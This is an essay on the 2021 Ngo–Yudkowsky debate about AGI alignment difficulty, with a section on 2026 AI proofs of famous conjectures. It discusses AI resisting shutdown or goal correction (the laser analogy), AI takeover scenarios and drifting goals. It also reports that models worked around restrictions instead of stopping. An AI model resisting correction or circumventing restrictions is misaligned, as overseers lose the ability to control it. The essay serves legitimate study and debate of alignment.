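# The Ngo–Yudkowsky debate on evolution, hominids and the difficulty of alignment

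## What the 2021 exchange was about and the ideas it assumes

In September and October 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in writing how difficult it will be to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), that is, to build it so that it reliably does what its makers intend. An AGI is an AI that can learn and reason across roughly the range of tasks a human can. Nobody had built one by then, so they drew on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, and on the evolution of the human mind, the only process then known to have produced a general intelligence.

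### The debaters and the format

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and had been writing about those dangers for about twenty years. Ngo was an AI safety researcher who had written a report on the safety of AGI from first principles. Filan (2022) later interviewed him about the report and the debate in *13 - First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. He kept time, stepped in when he thought they were talking past each other, and wrote long notes between sessions.

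Ngo and Yudkowsky held their first two sessions on 5 and 8 September, on a Discord server that MIRI had set up. Each lasted more than three and a half hours, including breaks. Between sessions, Ngo drafted summaries in shared documents and Yudkowsky corrected them phrase by phrase. In a third session, on 14 September, they discussed what counts as evidence for a theory of intelligence, and then how governments might react to AI. Ngo had spent most of the debate probing Yudkowsky's views, and on 25 September he circulated a written case for his own. The last session, which MIRI dates to 4 October, was about scientific reasoning, and much of it dealt with whether GPT-3 could match a person of modest ability at science.

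*2021 MIRI Conversations* records that Rob Bensinger edited and posted the logs. They belong to a longer series, the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", in which other researchers also took part. The three September chat sessions open the series, and Ngo's written case and the October session come in its third and last part. Publication had begun by 25 November 2021, when Bensinger quoted from readers' discussion of the second log. The final log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), came out on 2 March 2022.

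The logs are nearly unedited. Yudkowsky noted afterwards that he had come with things to say while Ngo had come with questions, so some of Yudkowsky's early answers look evasive. Some remarks are also loosely worded. On 14 September he wrote that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars reached the market. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if".

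### Where they agreed and where they parted

Ngo opened by conceding that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs "seems very difficult". He was relatively optimistic because he expected AIs to be doing most of the work at some point, so he doubted that humans would have to face that version of the problem unaided.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about whether AI could help solve alignment before it became dangerous. Ngo thought it plausible that developers would build systems much better than humans at understanding the world but much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Such systems could make breakthroughs in alignment research before anyone built a system inclined to seize power. Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much the ability to understand the world and the ability to pursue goals have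 in common. He expected that an AI strong enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous unless somebody did difficult work to prevent it.

In the written case, Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research while still falling well short of general intelligence. Yudkowsky's marginal comment shows that the two disagreed less than it seemed. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in number theory, before the world ended. But he did not expect an AI that could safely design molecular machinery to come before the end. He regarded that as a different order of problem, and one that offered a path to decisive influence on the world.

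Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on alignment research, thought Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent too little time on this point, and he discussed it with Yudkowsky in the final log. Shah called the claim that narrow AI cannot improve on human alignment research a likely "major crux". Yudkowsky answered that the work itself is powerful enough to make such systems dangerous, however narrowly they do it. Ngo objected to the word "narrow" because he meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including quite general ones that answer questions. He pointed out that humans are also general intelligences, so generality alone does not bring the power to destroy the world. The dispute is then about how much useful work AI can do below the level at which it becomes lethal.

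Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other, but Ngo ended his written case by saying that he now thought AI risk was higher than before. This was mostly because the interventions he had hoped for seemed to need more competent effort than governments were likely to supply. He had found Yudkowsky's arguments about cognition less convincing than he expected.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky set a demanding standard for useful AI. He supposed that, in the best case, a few actors would have AGI for three months to two years before it spread to people who would destroy the world with it. Within that time, somebody would have to use the first AGI to stop the others. He called such a feat a pivotal act. It would have to be something humans cannot do on their own, since otherwise they could do it now, and the AI would have to do it without killing everyone.

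Yudkowsky's usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He stressed that he did not intend anyone to do this. The example shows how powerful he thought the AI had to be, and he said the act he actually had in mind would be easier to align.

Ngo's candidate was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this a bad first choice because it requires the AI to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, both of which he ranked as more dangerous than nanotechnology. He judged most of Ngo's proposals for safer systems by whether the system could still help save the world. Ngo suggested, for example, an agent that does good experimental science for a few hours or days but loses the thread over a month because nobody trained it to have long-term memory. Yudkowsky allowed that limits of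 this sort could reduce the danger, but asked what anyone would do with the intelligence "thus weakened", since a system can be perfectly safe and still save nobody. He knew of no theorem whose machine-checkable proof would rescue the world, but said he would switch at once to theorem-proving AI if someone could name one.

Ngo complained that the framing "builds in doom by default". If one grants that the world ends unless a single dramatic act prevents it, optimists have to name that act, and lesser measures don't count. Ngo expected the first AIs of this kind to create great wealth and useful science, in a world that would by then take AGI far more seriously. He still agreed to argue within the framing, and later proposed two less dramatic acts. One was to monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work together without fear of secret racing. The other was to produce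 evidence alarming enough that world leaders would slow development. Yudkowsky thought the first was politically unrealistic. He classed the second as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain in which to attempt alignment.

I​n my reading the complaint is fair as far as it goes.

Yudkowsky's standard follows from his expectation that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AGI from AGI that could end the world. If the world had longer, AI that merely sped up safety research would be valuable even without a decisive act. Asking which task the AI will perform still helps prevent a real error, which is to judge its power and its safety by imagining two different systems. In the final log, Yudkowsky described people who picture an AI handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but picture the same AI giving a mathematician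 a hint when asked how safe it is.

### What "by default" means

Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything in the dialogue as his "main" idea or "key" point. He wanted them to write instead that he "replied that" something, or that he sketched a scenario in a conversation in September 2021. He explained that he fits his arguments to whatever the other person doubts, so different questions would have led him to emphasize different points. When Shah used the phrase "main argument" in a draft summary, Yudkowsky objected again, and the version published in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) has "His argument in this dialogue".

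Yudkowsky also repeatedly objected when Ngo made his claims unconditional, and this correction affects the substance. In his first summary, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky thought our alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky rejected the unconditional "will", and they settled on a claim about the current trajectory. When Ngo later suggested that, in Yudkowsky's view, an AI able to solve hard problems must search in a very general way, Yudkowsky answered that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space". He said that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but his claim was about what the first workable methods will probably produce in the time available.

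He illustrated the difference with cars. An engineer could in principle build a system that drives red cars expertly and cannot drive blue ones. But ordinary training on red cars will produce a system that can drive blue cars too, because the two skills are nearly the same.

Because of this qualifier, a harmless but very capable AI would be evidence against Yudkowsky's claim if it came out of ordinary training, but not if it took decades of special design. He also allowed for surprises, which he called "miracles", though on 14 September he put the chance of being saved by one below 10%. Ngo had taken the word to mean something of negligible probability. After they cleared that up, Ngo said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about AI cognition.

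### Natural selection and gradient descent

Evolution entered the debate because there are few examples of general optimisation processes. Yudkowsky told Ngo in their 14 September session that "we have only two major datapoints in our dataset, natural selection and humans".

An optimiser here means any process that searches among possibilities and tends to keep those that score well on some measure. Natural selection is an optimiser in this sense, although it has no foresight and nobody runs it. Organisms differ, they inherit some of their differences, and gene variants whose carriers leave more copies become more common. Small advantages compound over generations. In the simplest textbook model, a variant that leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rival goes from one in a thousand to half the population in about 700 generations.

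The measure in this case is inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread, counting copies passed on through relatives as well as through its own offspring. Relatives count in proportion to shared descent, one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. The biologist W. D. Hamilton formulated the rule that selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness, *b* the number of extra offspring the relative gains and *c* the number the helper gives up. Selection therefore favours forgoing one child so that a full sister can raise three more, since ½ × 3 is more than 1, but not doing the same for a first cousin, since ⅛ × 3 is less than 1.

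Gradient descent is the method by which developers train neural networks. A network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. The developers choose a loss function, *L*, which measures the network's error; for GPT-3 it measured how badly the network predicted the next fragment of a text. The training program then works out how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves all of them a small step in the direction that reduces it:

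θ_new = θ_old − η∇*L*(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇*L* for the slope of the error and η for the step size. Repeating this update many times turns an arbitrary function into a capable one.

The analogy between the two processes runs as follows.

| | Human mind | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimiser (the process that shapes the mind from outside) | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
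| What it adjusts | Genes | Network parameters |
| What it scores | Inclusive genetic fitness | Loss or reward |
| What results | A brain with its own abilities and desires | A network with its own abilities and, perhaps, goals |

In both columns, the score does not depend directly on what happens inside the mind. Selection favours whatever leaves descendants, and gradient descent favours whatever lowers the error, however it works internally. The two processes are far from an exact match, and Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent works very differently from a search over genes. Selection changes the brain only through the genome, so each person has to learn most things afresh, while gradient descent adjusts the working network itself. Much of Ngo's case rests on such differences.

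### Two separate arguments from evolution

Yudkowsky used the human example for two purposes, the first of which concerns ability. Our ancestors were never selected for spaceflight or nuclear physics, yet the brains that evolved for life on the savannah turned out to be capable of both. If selecting for some abilities also produces others in this way, then training an AI hard enough on science may also give it the ability to outmanoeuvre people.

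The other idea concerns goals. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, but people do not generally try to maximise it. In the first session, Ngo suggested training an AI to be obedient. Yudkowsky replied that hard optimisation yields "contextual correlates" of the target, meaning things that accompanied it during training. An AI rewarded for obedience might end up wanting one of those instead.

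Either argument could be right without the other, but the catastrophe Yudkowsky feared requires an AI with both the ability to take over the world and the wrong goals. If abilities come bundled but training reliably instils the intended goals, an AI trained to do research would be able to take over but would not want to. If goals drift but abilities stay separate, a theorem-prover might acquire a strange preference about proofs but have no means of acting on it outside mathematics.

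Participants in the series treated these positions as separate. Shah and Yudkowsky agreed that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning, by which Yudkowsky means choosing actions for their outcomes. But Shah thought there was a real chance that such reasoning would be aimed at a good enough goal without much special effort. Soares, who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism, made the same division in his notes. The mathematics made him confident that a powerful plan would be directed at something, but gave him no confidence about what that would be. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a later conversation, also treats the difficulty of instilling the right goals and the conditions for consequentialism as two questions.

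The evidence can be divided in the same way. Whether a chimpanzee raised in a rich enough culture could learn a trade is relevant to how abilities arise, but not to whether training instils the goals it rewards. The popularity of contraception is relevant only to the question about goals.

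## Whether solving hard problems requires pursuing goals

Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could be both safe and very useful because he thought that solving a hard problem involves selecting actions or plans based on the outcomes they lead to. He called this kind of cognition "consequentialism". In moral philosophy, the word instead names the theory that an act is right or wrong because of its results.

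In his first session with Ngo, Yudkowsky described pursuing a goal as a search that uses two functions. The first, *R*, takes an input, such as an action, to its result, and the second, *S*, gives the result a score. The search looks for an input *x* that makes *S*(*R*(*x*)) high. A chess program does this when it tries out moves, works out the positions they lead to and rates those positions. From outside, such a search appears as the same result reached from different starting points. For example, a person finds food in different environments by making different movements, so something in them must select movements that end in food.

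### From one hard task to the others

Yudkowsky never numbered the steps of his argument, but his replies to Ngo fit together roughly like this:

1. Some tasks are so hard that an AI will do them by searching among possible actions for those with the right outcome.
2. The patterns of thought that carry out this search are much the same from task to task.
3. Training on a hard task tends to produce these shared patterns before it produces a separate solution for each part of the task.
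4. An AI that has become good at one hard task is therefore close to being good at others, including dangerous ones such as outmanoeuvring people.

He meant all of this to hold by default, for the first methods likely to work. His reason for the third step was that a hard task contains many subproblems, and training will usually find one set of overlapping patterns that handles them all before it finds a different trick for each. He thought this set would also work on problems outside the task.

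The red and blue cars illustrate this. Yudkowsky allowed that developers might train an AI to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them.

The example is persuasive because paint makes no difference to driving. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the difference between proving theorems and manipulating people is as minor, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had much success explaining what such tasks have in common. He argued instead that people who don't know what mathematicians reuse from ordinary reasoning about tools and other humans will predictably imagine the abilities to be more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear. Because ignorance can lead to either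 error, appealing to it supports neither position.

Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence that reasoning can be separated from agency, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that it worked by "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He and Ngo used "shallow patterns" to mean large stores of memorised regularities that do not carry over to new domains, and "deep patterns" to mean problem-solving structure that does. They agreed that a rough test for telling the two apart was to give the system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it failed. Yudkowsky conceded that this test was already giving awkward results. He would have liked to say that a model might learn 27 × 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres, but Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown that the two skills are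 closely related.

Ngo used mathematics as his test case for a safe but superhuman system. He imagined training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps by having one system set problems for another, and expected it to go far beyond human level without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said a shallow mind might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, by memorising a vast number of proof patterns and searching very deeply among them. Human mathematicians pursue goals, he said, since they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones, but an outer search program, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, might supply that direction without the AI reflecting on itself. Ngo replied that he meant an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do.

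Yudkowsky thought science was different, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to plan experiments to tell them apart. Ngo thought these requirements came in degrees, since analysing data from a particle collider takes much less influence over the world than running a company. Yudkowsky thought the amount of influence mattered less than the machinery needed to exert it. He said that asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking for a hundred million.

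### Cats, time machines and hypothetical planners

In the second session, Ngo offered the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, as an example of impressive cognition that involves no search. He would call what it does pattern recognition. Yudkowsky largely accepted this, but replied that no animal consists only of a visual cortex.

Ngo then asked where in an animal the search happens. He suggested that when a cat hunts a mouse, most of it happens between the visual cortex and the motor cortex. Yudkowsky answered that it may not be in any single place. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, many parts of its brain change slightly, and the next hunt draws on the changed patterns. None of these patterns need be a search in itself, but they all point towards catching the mouse because earlier successes and failures shaped them. Humans also search explicitly through imagined plans,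 which he thought was part of why they have spaceships and cats do not.

If Yudkowsky is right, finding no planner inside a network does not show that the network is harmless. His answer also makes the theory harder to test, because it is hard to name a capable system that would count against it.

Yudkowsky's next example was a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If instructions for nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine may well emit them, although it has no thoughts or wishes. He concluded that the danger comes from how strong and effective the search is, however it works inside. Ngo asked why gradient descent should produce anything like this, out of all the systems that score well on a loss function. Yudkowsky said that it depends on how hard one optimises, and repeated his reasoning about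 subproblems. The time machine is a good way to separate danger from personality. But it has every possible output available to it, whereas a trained network has only those that its training equipped it to find, so we can't judge from the example how closely real systems will resemble it.

Ngo returned to the visual cortex and asked why, if it can recognise objects without choosing them for their consequences, a planning system couldn't produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky said that this was asking for "nonwet water", since a plan is a path to an outcome whatever produced it. Ngo then described a planner that is given a situation and a goal and returns a plan, even when the situation is imaginary. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system was possible and might be noticeably less dangerous, but he had three reservations. Training a system on hypothetical problems might not produce one that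 cares only about hypothetical problems. An output that would kill its operators in the imagined situation might also kill them in the real one. And somebody could describe the real world to it, which he thought would take about one line of code.

On 10 September Ngo wrote down the distinction he had been looking for. A system can reason about consequences to answer a question without choosing its answer as a means to its own goals. He reserved the term "consequentialist" for systems that use their problem-solving skills to choose actions that achieve goals. I think Ngo is right that this matters for safety, because a planner that only answers questions has no motive to mislead the person who consults it. But Yudkowsky is right that this offers little protection, because a person who carries out a plan they don't understand lets the planner affect the world through them.

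### Coherence, lasers and rulebooks

Yudkowsky expected the parts of a capable mind to work together, a property he called coherence. In his example, an agent trades five apples for two oranges, and later trades the two oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple and gained nothing. If it keeps repeating the two trades, it will lose an apple each round until it has four left, too few to trade again. No consistent set of preferences could produce this behaviour. The agent would have to prefer two oranges to five apples and four apples to two oranges, and therefore four apples to five, although it wants apples.

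Training that punishes waste will tend to remove losses of this kind. Under certain assumptions, mathematicians have proved that an agent free of them acts as if it were maximising expected utility, which means that it rates each action *a* by adding up the value *U* of every possible outcome *o*, weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Yudkowsky thought real minds only approximate this. The theorems leave open what an agent wants, so an AI could be perfectly coherent while caring only about proofs, and coherence alone would not make it dangerous.

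Soares, in his notes of 12 September, used coherence to explain why a powerful AI might resist correction. He compared a plan that works to a laser, in which all the light points the same way. To hit a small, distant target, the plan has to refocus the beam when fog scatters it and redirect it when mirrors deflect it. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and trying to change its goal is like putting up mirrors. Humans want the plan to overcome every obstacle except these. Yudkowsky called it a good analogy and added that a roomful of people had spent several days at a workshop trying to design an AI that accepts being switched off, and every design had failed.

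The analogy explains why an AI will not come to tolerate correction just by becoming more competent. It doesn't show that such tolerance is unattainable, and Soares did not claim that it was. A designer can try to make the AI treat a shutdown order differently from fog, but it is unclear whether that difference survives hard training.

Ngo had also wondered whether a mind could run on something like rules, such as obedience. Yudkowsky asked why, then, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. Someone who pursues the goal can observe the situation and work out what to do, but a rulebook would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that". Ngo accepted the point and withdrew his claim as too general. Jaan Tallinn, who was following the debate, defended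 rules on different grounds, saying that people prefer rule-bound partners because they are easier to trust, and accept some loss of competence in return. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against an AI that has only rules than against one that searches for good plans within a few firm limits.

### The dispute over evidence

By the third session, on 14 September, Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was trusting an abstraction too much, and that he had done so before. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had put great weight on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design, with each improved version making the next improvement. AI then advanced a long way without it. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been about what happens once an AI is already very capable, and that this part still stood. He said his mistake was to overlook a duller route,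 in which developers use far more computing power and it simply works. Ngo answered that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it relies on nothing else intervening, and Yudkowsky accepted this.

Ngo then asked what successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Yudkowsky pointed to the Apollo programme, saying that if you train "protein blobs" to run around the savannah, they also go to the moon. He added everyday cases, such as the prediction that someone stopped by a regulation from making money in one way will look for another. Ngo objected that everybody knew this already. He said people easily overrate a theory that fits facts they have seen, and scientists guard against this by asking for predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky returned to his two data points, natural selection and humans, and argued that anyone who refuses to reason from them will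 rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it more serious that the theory had predicted nothing new about those two.

Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in the public comments, which Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce. Yudkowsky argued that expected utility is more like probability theory or calculus than like Newton's law of gravity. With calculus, he argued, one checks whether the planets behave as the equations require rather than asking for a bold prediction. Ngo said that he first needed to know whether "consequentialism" was a definite idea or only an evocative metaphor, and that he used new predictions to find out.

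Apollo shows that an optimiser can produce abilities far beyond anything it selected for, but a single case can't show that other optimisers will do the same by default. Ngo's complaint is a reason to be less confident in Yudkowsky's conclusion, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Yudkowsky did make one forecast that night that researchers can test on later systems. He said that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood, and divide its resources among competing plans accordingly.

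### Ngo's own case and Shah's response

Ngo began the argument he circulated on 25 September with past successes in AI. People had once thought that chess required something close to full human reasoning, but a program that is nearly useless for anything else mastered it. Other systems then succeeded at Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding, and none of them could do the others' work. He expected specialized systems to succeed at theorem-proving, programming and much research too.

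Ngo also rejected a sharp line between shallow and deep. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others, so memorisation gradually becomes intelligence. He said he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky agreed about the first step, but doubted that networks built like GPT would keep getting deeper until they matched humans.

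Ngo thought most of the danger would come from training that rewards an AI for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He considered this a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments, arguing that setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. Ngo supported his case with an account of how humans came to differ from chimpanzees.

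Shah (2022) shared Yudkowsky's view of high-impact plans but was more optimistic. He argued that a safeguard can be useful without solving the whole problem if it raises the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal. For example, an AI that states plans but does not carry them out can cause extinction only if its plans are so complicated that the people following them fail to notice where they lead. Shah thought there was a fair chance that such measures would hold until AI could perform a pivotal act. He also expected AI's rules of thumb to become less shallow gradually, whereas he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change.

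Yudkowsky commented on Shah's draft that plans strong enough to save the world are dangerous in human hands too, and that an AI producing weaker plans is no more useful than a rock. This leaves out plans that would help without being decisive, and Shah's hope depends on how many such plans exist.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI has since done what Ngo expected of it in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI's systems settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. In September they settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October the company released more than 700 results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million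 lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an old thought experiment, possibly due to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone. The real proof involved nothing like this. This favours Ngo, who thought an AI could be superhuman at proving theorems without having ambitions about the world. It does not refute Yudkowsky, who had said in 2021 that he could accept such a proof coming before the end of the world.

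Neither of them, though, had pictured the kind of system that did it. Yudkowsky's concession was about a shallow specialist with a search program attached, and Ngo's first example was an AI trained on theorems. Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Claude is a large language model. The leading provers of 2026 are general models that also write software and answer everyday questions, and developers often run them as agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Their mathematical ability arrived together with many others, much as Yudkowsky's second and third steps suggest. But they descend from GPT-3, and he had suspected that merely enlarging such networks would not make them deep enough. Developers also added training that rewards correct solutions and let the models reason for longer on harder problems. GPT-3 had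 no way to spend longer on a harder problem, which Yudkowsky had given as a reason to think that AGI would not look exactly like it.

The models improved step by step, which fits Shah's and Ngo's views, but the speed surprised almost everyone. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

It is harder to say how far the prover was pursuing a goal. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Alpöge got the proof by patiently prompting an unreleased model, so a person supplied at least some of the direction. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared Alpöge and the model to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. There are signs outside mathematics of the persistence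 that worried Soares. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions, they had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Such persistence within a single task still falls far short of holding a goal for months.

Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning because he expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. He called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a statement reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) agrees that AI research will speed up but finds it reassuring that superhuman research came before broad autonomy in the real world, even though the laboratories were training for both.

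Ngo's larger hope was that AI would make breakthroughs in alignment, and the proofs are weaker evidence for that. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a proposed way of aligning a superhuman AI will work. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the first session, saying that helping to solve alignment had little in common with producing a machine-readable proof.

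## What hominid evolution shows about general ability

Yudkowsky drew on hominid evolution for his view that skill at one hard task brings skill at others. On 8 September Ngo asked him what separates a human-level chess player from a human-level coloniser of galaxies. Yudkowsky answered that part of the difference is generality, which comes from the ability to learn new domains. Humans have far more generality than chimpanzees, although natural selection did not put our ancestors through an obviously wider range of environments.

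### From handaxes to power plants

He went on to sketch how this might have happened:

1. Early hominids became somewhat more intelligent, possibly because they preferred mates who chipped neat flint handaxes "or whatever".
2. Their brains reached a point at which scheming against other humans brought large gains in fitness, so selection for intelligence became much stronger.
3. Outwitting people depends on predicting them, so selection improved the ability to model other minds.
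4. A brain that can model other apes can turn the same ability on itself.
5. Once it could reflect on its own thinking, its intelligence became much more general.

Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness throughout hominid evolution, and the savannah stayed the same. Genes that spread because they helped hominids make handaxes and scheme later enabled humans to build nuclear power plants, even though nuclear power had not helped anyone have more children. If AI training works the same way, developers cannot use the training score to predict which abilities an AI will acquire.

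Anthropologists would question the first two steps. Marek Kohn and Steven Mithen proposed in 1999 that finely made handaxes advertised their makers to potential mates, but April Nowell and Melanie Chang argued in 2009 that the evidence does not support this. This dispute matters little, because the argument works with any early rise in intelligence. The second step is more important. The idea that social competition drove primate intelligence is old, and Robin Dunbar found that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex. But when Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017, diet predicted brain size better than social life did. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled how much energy a growing brain uses and helps to obtain. Their model best reproduced human brain and body size when about 60% of the challenges came from the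 environment, 30% from cooperating with others against the environment, 10% from competition between groups and almost none from competition between individuals.

That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it goes against an explanation in which scheming was the main cause. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposes instead that as groups accumulated know-how about cooking, hunting and tools, individuals gained more from a brain that was good at learning from others, and better learners accumulated more know-how. Learning from people also requires modelling them, so Yudkowsky's last three steps could still follow. But culture is part of the cause in Henrich's account, and Ngo based much of his case on culture.

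### Ngo's objections to the analogy

Ngo first raised the genomic bottleneck, the idea that selection favoured brains that could learn almost anything because the genome can pass on so little of what parents know. If the genome could have passed on more, he said, individuals would have been much worse at novel tasks. Yudkowsky agreed, and allowed that an AI trained without such a bottleneck might take longer to generalise dangerously, at least if it only proved theorems and a separate program did the searching. Gradient descent adjusts the network directly, so there is less pressure for it to produce a general learner. Developers may restore that pressure, though, because customers want a system that can learn an unfamiliar job from a few instructions.

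Ngo next argued that evolution selected human brains for survival and hardly at all for science, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted this "in a certain broad sense", but repeated his warning that such abilities have more in common than people imagine.

Ngo also suggested that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles taking over a tribe. Yudkowsky replied that this was not the only reason, and Ngo agreed. When Tallinn mentioned differences between men and women as possible evidence, Yudkowsky answered that men may seek power for "nonsmart reasons", but that sufficiently smart men and women follow the same reasoning. He later cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped develop utility theory and took an interest in politics as well as science. Von Neumann is weak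 evidence against Ngo because the same evolutionary history shaped his brain.

Yudkowsky also argued from what animals can't do. A beaver builds dams with specialised abilities, and he wondered whether an AI could build nanotechnology in the same way, without any general ability to learn. He noted that no animal has evolved to smelt iron and make itself claws, though they would be useful. Ngo replied that evolution also struggles with things human engineers find trivial, such as spinning wheels. He added that animals might have evolved very differently with a little help from humans, and that people can likewise fill the gaps in a less general AI. Yudkowsky had already granted that computers play chess and animals do not. Asked whether an AI could be superhuman at nanotechnology alone, he said "Perhaps, but not by default". The abilities animals lack are a poor guide to what engineers can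 build, because they reflect what a blind search over genes tends to miss.

Ngo then proposed measuring how much extra reward an AI nanoengineer would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. If the difference is very little, training should not push it towards understanding people. Yudkowsky objected that humans were not selected for developing nuclear power either, but gained it through abilities that were useful for other reasons. Ngo replied that this was true only because each human generation had to learn its goals afresh, which returned the discussion to the bottleneck.

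Yudkowsky's reply shows that an ability can appear without being rewarded. But in his account, selection strongly rewarded modelling people, and the ability to do nuclear engineering emerged as a by-product. His account therefore gives no example of the reverse, a mind that learned to understand people as a by-product of engineering. Whether that can happen hardly matters for language models, because they learn by predicting what people write, so training rewards them for modelling humans from the start.

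On 14 September Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about why human abilities had carried over to the modern world. Ngo said that people can pursue goals in a new environment only because they can reflect on how they do it, or because the new environment strongly resembles the old one. Yudkowsky answered "False" in the second log. He thought that the brain is large but the structure that makes it work is simple, and that a simple pattern can carry over even where the similarities are weak. Nuclear physics has so little in common with foraging that strong similarity seems an unlikely explanation. But people reached nuclear physics only after thousands of years of passing on what they had learned, so the brain's structure cannot be the whole explanation either.

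### Culture, thresholds and scale

In their October session, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the speed of the human take-off. Ngo had once been fairly persuaded by the argument that AIs would take off very fast because humans had, by biological standards. After considering the details, he changed his mind. He now thought that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human take-off, and that no similar shift would happen when people train AIs.

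Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have advantages humans lacked. Human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas developers could run more and more of an AI. Ngo pointed out that it was difficult at the time to improve a trained network by giving it more computing power as it ran. Yudkowsky expected people to invent better versions of any design with that limitation, and he was right, since today's reasoning models do improve when given more computing power as they run.

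He also argued more generally that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth trends, and that people imagine a smooth path for AI only because they do not yet know its history. Human history had a threshold at culture or communication, so he thought the history of AI would probably have some strange ones too. Ngo answered that humans will do whatever AIs cannot, which should smooth out the effects. Culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from.

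Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it could bypass the human economy entirely, because companies would add one new AI ability to a mostly human business and be content with the profits. People still fill gaps, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis, but this smoothing lasts only as long as the work needs them. Yudkowsky's thresholds are a reason not to extend a trend with confidence, but he could not say where they would be, so they are not a forecast of a jump.

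### Predictions about AI science

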